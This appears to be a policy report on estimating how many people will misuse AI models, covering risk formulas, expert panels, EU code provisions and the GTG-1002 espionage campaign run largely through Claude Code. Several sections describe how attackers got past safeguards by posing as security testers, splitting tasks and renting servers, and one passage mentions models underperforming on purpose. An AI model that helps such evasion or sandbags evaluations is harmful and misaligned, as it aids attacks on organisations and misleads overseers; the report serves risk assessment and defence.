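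Averages can mislead here because the most determined attackers may also be the most capable. Suppose one of the ten people makes 5.5 attempts a year and the model raises that person's chance of success by 8.1 percentage points, while the other nine average half an attempt each and gain 0.1 points. The group still averages one attempt and a gain of 0.9 points per person, but the expected number of extra successes is 0.45 a year, five times the 0.09 calculated from the averages. A developer should therefore apply the formula to each threat profile separately and add up the results.

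The formula also assumes that the model changes only the chance of success. The U.S. AI Safety Institute distinguishes three ways in which a model could increase cyberattacks. Automation lets each attacker make more attempts, attainment makes an attempt more likely to succeed, and accessibility lets more people try. To include all three, the developer calculates the total harm with the model and subtracts the total without it. If the model leads ten more people to try, the expected number of successes is 20 × 1% = 0.2 a year with the model and 10 × 0.1% = 0.01 without it. The difference is 0.19, more than twice the original estimate.

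### Which uncertainty matters most?

Here is the effect of changing one input at a time by a factor of ten, starting from 0.09 extra successes a year.

| Input | Starting value | Ten times lower | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| Share with harmful intent | 1 in a million | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| Attempts per person | 1 a year | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| Chance of success with the model | 1% | 0 | 0.99 |
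| Chance of success without it | 0.1% | 0.099 | 0 |

The formula multiplies the first three inputs and the harm per success, so raising or lowering any of them tenfold changes the expected deaths by the same factor. The chances of success with and without the model have different effects because the formula subtracts one from the other. If attackers already succeed 1% of the time without the model, the model adds no expected deaths. But if their chance without it is even smaller than the developer thought, the estimate hardly changes.

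A developer therefore cannot tell from the formula alone which uncertainty matters most. That depends on how wide the plausible range is for each input, and these ranges differ greatly. The developer can count its accounts fairly precisely, but it may not know whether one user in 30,000 or one in 30 million has harmful intent.

Suppose the developer is 90% sure that the true value lies between those two figures. Suppose it also has 90% ranges of 0.3 to 3 for attempts per person and 0.3 to 3 percentage points for the rise in success. The developer can combine these ranges using Monte Carlo simulation, a common method in which a computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends this method for attack chains with several uncertain steps.

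If the inputs are independent and their uncertainty is symmetrical in ratio terms (a lognormal distribution), the middle estimate is still about 0.09 extra successes a year, with a 90% range from about 0.002 to about 4. Learning the exact share of users with harmful intent would narrow that range to between 0.02 and 0.5, while learning both the exact number of attempts and the exact rise in success would narrow it only to between 0.003 and 3. In this example, the developer should therefore fund research on intent before another uplift trial.

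The simulated results average about 1.4 extra successes a year, roughly fifteen times the middle estimate of 0.09. High results raise the average much more than low ones reduce it, because 4 is far above 0.09 and 0.002 is only slightly below it. Expected harm is an average, so a developer that multiplies its best guesses together will badly underestimate it when the uncertainty is this wide.

### Common crimes and rare catastrophes

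Multiplying likelihood by impact works best for a single severe event. The U.S. AI Safety Institute considers this method less practical for crimes that happen constantly, because nobody can model the likelihood of every phishing email. For these crimes, the institute suggests first estimating the harm that a type of crime already causes, then estimating how much a model might increase that harm.

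In its example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. The attacker can then do the same work in 80% of the time, and so make 25% more attempts (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). If this type of crime costs $400 million a year, the model adds $100 million a year. The developer doesn't need to estimate the number of criminals, as long as that number stays the same.

The institute cautions that losses are unlikely to rise by exactly 25%. They may rise by less if each additional target is harder to attack than the last, or by more if cheaper attacks attract new criminals. It recommends that developers look for targets that are now too unprofitable to be worth a skilled person's time. For example, a criminal who could extort $2,000 from a dental practice would lose money if the attack cost $5,000, but would profit if a model could do it for $50. Past crime figures would contain few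 such attacks, so a percentage increase applied to those figures would miss them.

The baseline also depends on which losses the developer counts. The guidance includes the cost of defences and indirect losses, such as revenue lost while systems are down. Harm to national security or privacy is harder to express in dollars, so the guidance allows developers to use other units.

For rare catastrophes, the institute goes back to multiplying impact by the increase in likelihood, because there is no regular rate of events to scale up. The estimate again depends on how many people would try to cause such a catastrophe.

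### What can records of attackers count?

Historical records are most useful for estimating how much harm a successful attack would do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that several of the costliest cyberattacks used worms, which are programs that spread by themselves between computers. A developer can use those cases to estimate the damage from a worm written with a model's help, without knowing how many people would write one.

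Records are much weaker evidence of how often rare attacks will occur. According to the guidance, limited historical data on chemical and biological attacks make the baseline risk hard to estimate. Suppose a developer finds three relevant attacks in 30 years. The average is one every ten years, but the data are compatible with a true rate from about one every 50 years to one every three or four years. The records also leave out people who gave up because an attack was too difficult.

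Crime data contain far more cases. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, drew on figures from police, government cybersecurity agencies, the security industry and the specialist press. They wanted a baseline without AI, and most of the statistics covered the previous two or three years, before attackers had widely adopted it. A developer who uses crime figures from 2026 would count some of AI's effect as part of the baseline.

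Crime figures usually count incidents or losses instead of people. A thousand ransomware attacks could be the work of a thousand criminals or of five gangs. The difference matters little when scaling up current losses, but it matters a lot when estimating how many more people might start committing these crimes with a model's help.

Threat-intelligence reports, in which AI developers and security companies describe attackers they have detected, come closer to counting dangerous users. They show that particular people tried to misuse a model, and often how. Murray and colleagues took their first list of attack types from Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), who had studied attempts to use AI in cyberattacks recorded by Google's Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, a security firm Google owns. The list included phishing, malware and attempts to overload a website. But phishing is only one step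 in an attack, so Murray and colleagues worked with cybersecurity experts to identify the full sequence of steps in each attack.

These reports give a minimum number of attackers, because they leave out everyone who escaped detection. If a developer bans 50 malicious accounts one year and 100 the next, the number of attackers may have doubled or the detectors may have improved. One person may also have held 20 of the accounts.

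A developer could estimate how many malicious users it has missed the way ecologists estimate animal populations, by sampling twice and counting the overlap. Suppose one detection team finds 40 malicious users and a second team, working independently, finds 30, including 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If the second team also found 30% of all malicious users, there are about 100 in total, 42 of whom neither team found. In practice, careful attackers will probably evade both teams for the same reasons, and the true total would then be higher than 100.

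Governments may have better information than developers about intent. The U.S. AI Safety Institute says government agencies can add to a developer's knowledge of its model with profiles of threat actors and assessments of how likely they are to attempt misuse. An agency might refuse to reveal how many groups it is watching, but a developer could still learn a lot from being told whether the number is above or below 50.

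### Asking experts for numbers

Where no records exist, developers can ask experts. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends structured methods such as the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see or discuss one another's reasoning, and then estimate again. For chemical and biological risks, it prefers panels that include both scientists and security specialists. Both kinds of expertise help in applying the formula, since a virologist can judge whether a novice could grow a virus but has no special knowledge of how many extremists want to grow one.

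Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change one type of attack. The experts gave ranges as well as best guesses, and discussed their disagreements with a facilitator between two rounds of estimates. They differed greatly in how uncertain they were. Their estimates of the chances of success varied less than their estimates of the number of attackers, how often they would attack and how much damage they would do. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Still, the result fits the example above, in which most of the uncertainty came from the number of people with harmful intent.

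Experts also share biases that discussion may not remove. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure or a much-discussed theoretical risk. A panel that met the week after a major AI-assisted break-in would probably give higher estimates than it would have a month earlier, even if the risk were the same.

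The method of combining estimates can matter as much as the choice of experts. If one expert expects a single attacker and another expects 1,000, the ordinary average is about 500 and the geometric mean (the square root of the two estimates multiplied together) is about 32, but neither expert believes either figure. Murray and colleagues instead ran a separate simulation for each expert and pooled the results, so the final range still shows the disagreement.

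### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI and other institutions built nine models of cyberattacks using four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage in dollars per success. The attackers span RAND's five tiers, from hobbyists who send phishing emails to states engaged in espionage. Two pairs of models differ only in the size of the target, which is a small or large company in one pair and a small or large infrastructure facility in the other. The researchers used these pairs to test whether AI lets attackers take on bigger and better-defended victims.

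The researchers divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics. In their model, an attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so modest help at each step adds up. They acknowledge that the model leaves out partial success and steps that help an attacker but aren't essential.

They then used scores on two benchmarks to estimate how the four factors would change as AI improved. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench is based on 40 real software flaws. An expert considers a model that can solve a task of a given difficulty and estimates how much it would help with, say, gaining access to a network. A developer can then test a new model on the benchmark and read off an estimate of risk. But neither benchmark measures social engineering, which means tricking people instead of machines, so the estimate in the phishing model depends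 on the assumption that hacking skill is some guide to skill at deceiving people.

The experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios. For the rest, Murray and colleagues experimented with language models simulating experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The models' probability estimates were close to the human ones, but their estimates of the increase in attackers, attempts and damage were often much lower. Their estimates also showed less uncertainty than the humans' did, especially for highly capable AI, where the humans disagreed most. Language models are therefore least suitable as substitutes for experts when the scenario involves highly capable AI, because that is where a developer most needs a realistic range.

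In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI available at the time than without it. Assuming that AI could reliably do every task in the benchmarks raised the estimate considerably further. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI. No single factor explained most of the increase, so a developer that measured only an attack's chance of success would miss much of the added risk.

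The team deliberately excluded scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, so seven out of nine is not evidence that AI makes most cyberattacks worse. They also assumed that every attacker has full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting past the safeguards or by running an altered open-weight model. A developer with effective safeguards would need to lower the estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that experts could identify exactly where they disagree.

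### Numbers or capability thresholds?

People disagree about whether such estimates should influence a release. Most developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for capabilities instead of risk. Murray and colleagues object that a developer cannot know how much its safeguards reduce risk, or whether they are sufficient, unless it measures that risk. They point to nuclear power and aviation, which moved from describing risk in words to quantifying it.

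The comparison with nuclear power has limits. A 1975 American study of reactor safety divided a possible disaster into component failures, estimated the probability of each and combined them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains that this method requires engineers to identify in advance most of the ways a system can fail. That is possible for a reactor with known parts, but much harder for a general-purpose model that people can use for almost anything. Unlike a failing reactor part, an attacker can also change plans when a safeguard blocks the first one.

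In comments to the U.S. AI Safety Institute on its first draft, GovAI researchers argued for capability thresholds because risk estimates are still too unreliable to determine whether to deploy a model, and developers can evaluate capabilities more reliably. But they considered risk thresholds more principled, because harm is what ultimately matters. They therefore recommended using risk estimates mainly to set the capability thresholds, and as one input to broader judgements.

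The institute's second draft is closer to this position. Practice 2.1 in the first draft recommended identifying a level of misuse risk that the organisation considers unacceptable. In the second, it recommends matching expected capabilities to safeguards, with the organisation's risk tolerance as one consideration. The EU code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but their tiers for deciding what is acceptable must refer to capabilities and may also include risk estimates.

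A capability threshold doesn't avoid the problem of counting attackers, however. Rearranging the formula gives the largest acceptable rise in the chance of success:

largest acceptable rise = tolerated harm per year ÷ (attempts per year × harm per success).

Suppose a developer tolerates one expected death a year and an attack would kill 1,000 people. With ten attempts a year, the model may raise each attempt's chance of success by no more than 0.01 percentage points. With 1,000 attempts a year, the limit is 0.0001 percentage points. A developer that calls a capability acceptable has therefore assumed, at least implicitly, some number of attempts. Both limits are far too small for a trial with a few hundred people to detect, so in practice the developer has to use a bottleneck assessment instead, which tests for one skill that attackers are thought to lack.

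The best argument for capability thresholds is that, in practice, a developer that wants to release a model can choose a low estimate of the number of attackers, and nobody can prove it wrong. It is harder to dispute that a model passed a test. People can also easily quote an estimate without its range, so "0.09 extra successes a year" may appear in a board presentation without the warning that the true figure could be 4.

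A developer can make some decisions without knowing the number of attackers. If one safeguard would block 90% of attempts and another would block half, the first prevents more harm whether there are ten attackers or 10,000, as long as attackers respond to both safeguards in the same way. The developer does need to estimate the number when deciding whether blocking 90% is enough.

For that decision, a developer can work backwards by calculating how many attempts would make the risk unacceptable. Suppose an attack would kill 1,000 people. A model that raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points exceeds the tolerance if there is more than one attempt every nine years, and few developers with millions of users could confidently rule that out. If the model raises the chance by only 0.0001 percentage points, exceeding the tolerance would take more than 1,000 attempts a year, which an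 expert panel might agree is implausible. In both cases, the developer can reach a conclusion without knowing the true number of attempts. For increases between these two, the conclusion depends on the estimated number of attackers, and the developer should publish the range it used.

Developers that follow the EU code must use "state of the art" methods for modelling and estimating systemic risk, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what those are. They compare two leading proposals. One is the scenario method that SaferAI uses. The other sets thresholds with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how each factor affects the chances of the others. A Bayesian network can represent the fact that a group skilled enough to break into a computer network is also more likely to move through it undetected, whereas simpler models often treat the two as independent. Developers can also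 update the diagram as test results and incidents come in. But someone still has to supply a probability for every link, and Jackson and colleagues note that it is difficult to get well-calibrated ones from experts.

They also describe a less exact method by Wisakanto and colleagues, who adapted the nuclear industry's approach to risk assessment for AI. Assessors trace routes from a system's features to a harm, place the risk in a band instead of assigning a single probability, and document their assumptions. When the number of attackers is a guess, a band such as "between one success in ten years and one in a thousand" reflects the uncertainty better than 0.09. It is still specific enough for critics to challenge its assumptions.

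## Where do these estimates fail, and how are they corrected?

A developer's estimate of who will misuse a model can leave out the real attacker or the real use, and an uncertainty range around the estimate will not reveal the omission.

OpenAI misjudged some of the ways people would misuse GPT-3, a language model it opened to outside developers in June 2020. The company had paid particular attention to disinformation for political influence campaigns. By March 2022, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses and had expected others to be less common.

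OpenAI also based one of its safeguards on a mistaken assumption. It limited the length of GPT-3's output because people in earlier influence campaigns had written long misleading texts by hand. A pilot study then found that such limits had little effect on rule-breaking, and the company came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk.

This is probably the closest published comparison between a developer's expectations of misuse and what happened later. It gives no forecast rates, so readers can't calculate how far off the expectations were. OpenAI's replay of old conversations did compare forecasts with later rates, but those forecasts covered the model's misbehaviour, not how many people would misuse it or what their aims would be.

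### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using the coding agent Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

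The group's members chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small jobs for several copies of Claude. The copies mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. People stepped in mainly to approve the next stage, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work and performed several operations per second at its peak. It based this estimate on request volumes and patterns of activity, which outsiders cannot easily check because the company holds the logs.

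Four months earlier, in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic had described the cyberattackers it was worried about. Its policy set no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, but in the card it used two levels from its safety scale, ASL-3 and ASL-4, to describe degrees of danger.

| | Assumptions in the system card, May 2025 | The campaign, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
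| Attacker | ASL-3: unsophisticated groups, or elite attackers running more operations at once. ASL-4: state-level attackers | A well-resourced state-sponsored group |
| How the model helps | ASL-3: by automating or speeding up attacks. ASL-4: most likely through expert skill at advanced stages, such as finding new flaws | By running mostly standard tools, quickly and against many targets |
| Tools | A terminal, a code editor and standard hacking tools, plus specialised attack software in some tests | Claude Code, standard hacking tools, browser automation and software that coordinated several copies of Claude |
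| Outcome | No "catastrophically risky" cyber capability found | About 30 targets and a handful of break-ins |

Anthropic had therefore foreseen this kind of attacker. The card mentioned elite attackers working in parallel with the help of specialised software, which comes close to describing GTG-1002. The test tools were realistic too. Anthropic's evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, but the company said in its announcement that it was still struck by how quickly they had evolved at scale.

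The card includes nine challenges in which the model had to exploit flaws in software on a remote server. It calls consistent success at them a likely minimum requirement for meaningful help with cyber operations, an assumption that now looks doubtful. Claude Opus 4 solved five and Claude Sonnet 4 solved three, and neither solved a hard one. But GTG-1002 relied very little on advanced exploits, so a model can apparently help an attacker by running ordinary tools at high speed, even if it fails the hardest challenges. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic's report doesn't name the model the group used, and a newer one might have done better on the challenges.

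The campaign does not prove that Anthropic was wrong about catastrophic capability. People still made the main decisions, and Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. A well-resourced state group could presumably have attacked many of these organisations without Claude, and Anthropic gives no estimate of how much longer that would have taken.

However, the card does not give readers enough information to judge how close Opus 4 was to being dangerous. Its most realistic tests used simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, but for these it reports only that Opus 4 generally did better than an older model. It gives no scores for these tests and no level of performance that would have caused concern.

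### The same method in other hands

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

Some of them were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. CyberScoop's coverage of the report also mentions a group of Chinese undergraduates who were producing exploits.

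The 2025 system card predicted that unsophisticated attackers would go after poorly defended targets or carry out more small attacks. A year later, Anthropic concluded that an attack's sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind it. Testers therefore cannot infer an attack's scale from the attacker's skill. The profile of one person with modest skills should now allow for dozens of simultaneous targets and thousands of attempts.

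These cases don't show how common such attackers are, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones and says they are not typical. The cases also don't show how attackers would use its strongest models. Only one case involved Fable or Mythos models, and it was illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Stronger safeguards may explain this, or other misuse of those models may have gone undetected.

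### Why forecasts of use go wrong

General-purpose models have too many uses for anyone to list. Anthropic's 2026 report describes work on conventional weapons as a category of misuse that is new since its previous report. In one case, a cell in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members already had the hardware and expertise with it. A developer that tested only for the four risks the EU code requires it to address would have missed this use, because none of them includes conventional weapons. Anthropic has since developed tests for weapons engineering and for locating people from fragments of information.

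People other than the developer also decide how a model is connected to other software. GTG-1002 connected Claude to its hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that ordinary companies use to connect models to databases and calendars. Most of the group's programming went into linking existing tools. Since then, public projects such as PentAGI have offered much of the same scaffolding to anyone who downloads it. Software published after a developer tests a model can let that model complete attacks that it could not complete during the test.

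Attackers also adapt to safeguards. GTG-1002's members told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences, and gave it tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. The Yemeni cell hid the purpose of its software and split the work across sessions. Russian freelancers building a swarm of attack drones used rented servers to get round Anthropic's country restrictions on Claude. If a developer bases a full-year forecast on a filter's success rate measured in the spring, the forecast will probably become too optimistic as attackers learn what works.

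Records of detected misuse are incomplete, and they overrepresent the kinds of misuse that are easier to detect. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and investigations. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of the accounts used AI to write malware and 6.5% used it to move through networks they had already broken into. This tenfold difference may reflect what attackers do, but it would also appear if the two uses were equally common and Anthropic were ten times as likely to detect malware writing.

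Some misuse looks like ordinary use. A Russian buyer of military and civilian goods asked Claude for supplier lists, price requests and tender documents, none of which would be suspicious on its own. The drone builders had nine accounts and used eight of them only for normal freelance work. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates spent about three weeks attacking organisations with an AI access key stolen from a victim, so the requests came through a legitimate customer's account.

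Developers see even less of what happens on models that people run themselves. A defence researcher in China building software to plan attacks on air defences used Claude alongside a self-hosted model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the accounts, but it could not stop the researcher from using the self-hosted model. Mishcon de Reya suggests that more sophisticated attackers may prefer such models. If so, a developer's records will be least complete for these attackers, whom it most needs to know about.

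Most of these causes lead developers to underestimate danger, but forecasts can also be too high. The experts who predicted the results of the eight-week laboratory trial overestimated how many novices would succeed.

### Corrections in the EU code

The European Commission's code of practice has several provisions that help developers find and correct mistaken assumptions.

The safety margin in Measure 4.1 allows for error in advance. When setting it, a developer must consider, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Suppose a developer's last four estimates of the number of malicious accounts were too low by factors of 2, 3, 3 and 8. It would then have a reason to multiply its next estimate by at least 8. Without comparing its estimates with later counts, a developer would have no such basis for choosing a margin.

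Measure 3.5 requires monitoring after release. Suggested methods include reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, and records of users who break the rules. A developer can also look for patterns of use in public forums, software repositories and known malware. These outside sources are especially useful for downloadable models, since malware may contain traces of the model that wrote it even if the developer never saw the conversation. However, they reveal only attackers who leave public traces.

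The same measure gives outside evaluators a role after release. Unless a model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model, the developer must give an adequate number of them free access to its most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators who were not involved in the original assessment may notice an attacker or a tool missing from it.

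Measure 1.3 requires developers to review their whole safety framework at least every 12 months, covering both current use and the use they expect over the following year. If new models' cyber capabilities kept doubling every six months, they would quadruple between annual reviews. The measure therefore requires an earlier review if a developer has reasonable grounds to think its framework is no longer adequate. An incident involving another company's similar model can be enough, so GTG-1002 could have been grounds for a review at companies other than Anthropic.

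Developers must also put their expectations in writing. Under Measure 7.1, the report on each model describes how people have used it and how the developer expects them to use it. Under Measure 7.3, the report also explains the uncertainties and assumptions about the model's use and its integration into AI systems. For the tutoring app, the developer might write that it expects pupils to use the model in short chats, assumes nobody will automate those chats, and is unsure how many adults will open accounts. Monitoring can later confirm or contradict each statement.

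These reports go to the EU's AI Office. The public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the developer can remove sensitive details. Outside researchers may therefore never learn which users the developer expected.

Measure 5.1 and the U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidance both suggest widening access in stages, which limits the damage while the developer finds out whether its expectations were right. OpenAI similarly started GPT-3 as a private beta.

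The developer learns more from the stages if it makes a forecast for each one. Suppose it expects 5 malicious accounts among its first 10,000 customers and finds 20. Before opening the model to a million people, it should raise its forecast from 500 malicious accounts to at least 2,000. If the first customers were vetted, the true number may be even higher.

### What should trigger a new test?

Measure 7.6 lists reasons to update a model's report, and an update involves repeating the risk assessment, apart from any earlier work that is still valid. Measure 1.2 adds lighter tests at points the developer chooses in advance. Together they suggest these triggers:

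| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| The model changes | The developer trains it further on code |
| The model gets new tools or more computing power | The tutoring app gains a code interpreter, or users can pay for ten hours of work on one problem |
| Access widens | The developer opens an API to the public |
| Use or integration differs from the forecast | Companies connect a chat model to laboratory equipment |
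| An incident or near miss occurs, with this model or a similar one | Attackers use a rival's coding agent for espionage |
| The old tests no longer seem valid | A public hacking framework gets much better results than the testers' own scaffolding |
| A condition named in the report comes true | The report assumed that only schools had access, and a reseller starts offering accounts |
| Time passes | Six months have gone by since the last report |

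If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It cannot do this for a framework that someone else publishes, so it has to test soon after learning of the framework. The code calls only for an update within a reasonable time.

The six-month rule covers a developer's most capable models on the market. It does not apply if, for example, the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed, or a more capable model is due within a month. Fixed review schedules are a useful backstop but can be too slow. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign about four months after it published the Claude 4 system card, so a review at six or twelve months would have come too late.

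The main weakness of these triggers is that capabilities, use and integrations must have changed "materially" to require an update, and the code gives no figure for this. A developer could set its own figures before release, for example by committing to a new test if more than 1% of API customers run the model unattended for over an hour, or if an outside team's scaffolding raises a test score by ten percentage points. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but a regulator could check whether the developer had kept to them.

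New tests are less useful if the developer cannot act on the results. Measure 4.2 lists restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model among the possible responses to unacceptable risk, but once people have downloaded the model, the developer can only stop distributing it and warn defenders.

### How well do developers state their assumptions?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

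The companies scored low on the parts that matter most for predicting use. The median score was 16% for risk identification, which includes looking for unknown risks and modelling how harm would occur. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for new risks, and tended to focus on fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A company with such a framework has no planned way to notice that engineers are using its model to build missiles. All twelve companies also scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate.

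Vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its promises. Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened between versions without a clear justification. The EU code addresses part of this problem by requiring companies to log what changed in a framework and why.

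The scores are low partly because of the standard used. AI companies have had a few years to develop their methods, compared with decades for nuclear power and aviation. A fairer comparison may be with what the companies have shown to be possible. A framework that combined the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The study is limited evidence about assumptions because its scores cover whole frameworks, depend partly on the scorers' judgement, and measure written commitments rather than what companies do. Some companies have also revised their frameworks since. But Zhang's review of policies in April 2026 is consistent with the study's findings, since three of the twelve developers he studied described no attacker.

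### Can developers justify their assumptions yet?

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers who use test results to argue that a model is safe to list and justify each assumption behind the argument. Independent experts would review the justifications, and the developer would publish them unless they could alert attackers to new methods. If the experts found the justifications inadequate, the developer could not continue.

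For a model that already exists, the argument depends on three main assumptions:

- The testers have considered every relevant route to harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real attack.
- The testers have got close enough to the model's best performance.

The second assumption holds only if success at the test task is necessary for the attack, and the GTG-1002 case shows why this needs to be justified. Anthropic had suggested that success at its remote-server challenges was close to necessary, but the campaign gives a reason to doubt that. Outsiders can see which step to question because the company published its reasoning and not only the scores.

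Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, at least with a lot of expert help. Testers can have an advantage over attackers, for example if they can fine-tune a version without refusals while the public gets only a monitored API. That advantage shrinks or disappears once anyone can download the model. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumptions for harm that a model causes on its own, since it might find routes that no human would consider or might underperform on purpose.

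Forecasts about future models are harder to justify. Developers often watch for a lesser ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one, as a warning sign. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can show that the lesser ability must come first, or that the gap will be long enough to act in.

The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, and were the contacts for its response to the first draft of the U.S. guidance on misuse. In that response, *Request for Comments on the AISI Draft Document* (2024), MIRI supports most of the guidance's aims but doubts that developers can carry it out effectively. MIRI argues that evaluations and risk assessments are so uncertain that their results may not be a useful guide to action, perhaps for the foreseeable future, and warns that they could create a false sense of security.

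MIRI would like numerical limits, such as no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that a deployment kills over 1,000 people, but concedes that no good methods exist for determining whether a model has crossed such a limit. It therefore recommends an independently assessed safety case for the most severe risks. For powerful models, it suggests that developers may need to use only deployments they can reverse, such as an API.

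Barnett and Thiergart's rule could stop most development of high-risk systems, because they say many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified. They accept this consequence because they think uncertainty calls for caution. People who expect large benefits from new models, or who think less careful competitors would take over, will object that the rule is too strict.

A developer can disclose which users it tested for without settling that dispute. If it cannot prove that only novices will use its model for biology, it can still state that it tested only for novices. According to Anthropic's 2026 report, the company had directed the biological safeguards on its 2025 models mostly at novices because tests showed that those models could not meaningfully help experts. Readers who know that reason also know that the safeguards need to change once a model becomes useful to experts.

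MIRI also asked for a record of how accurately developers predict capabilities, and the second draft of the guidance includes a similar suggestion. Such records take time to build, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that there may be few generations of models left before models become dangerous.
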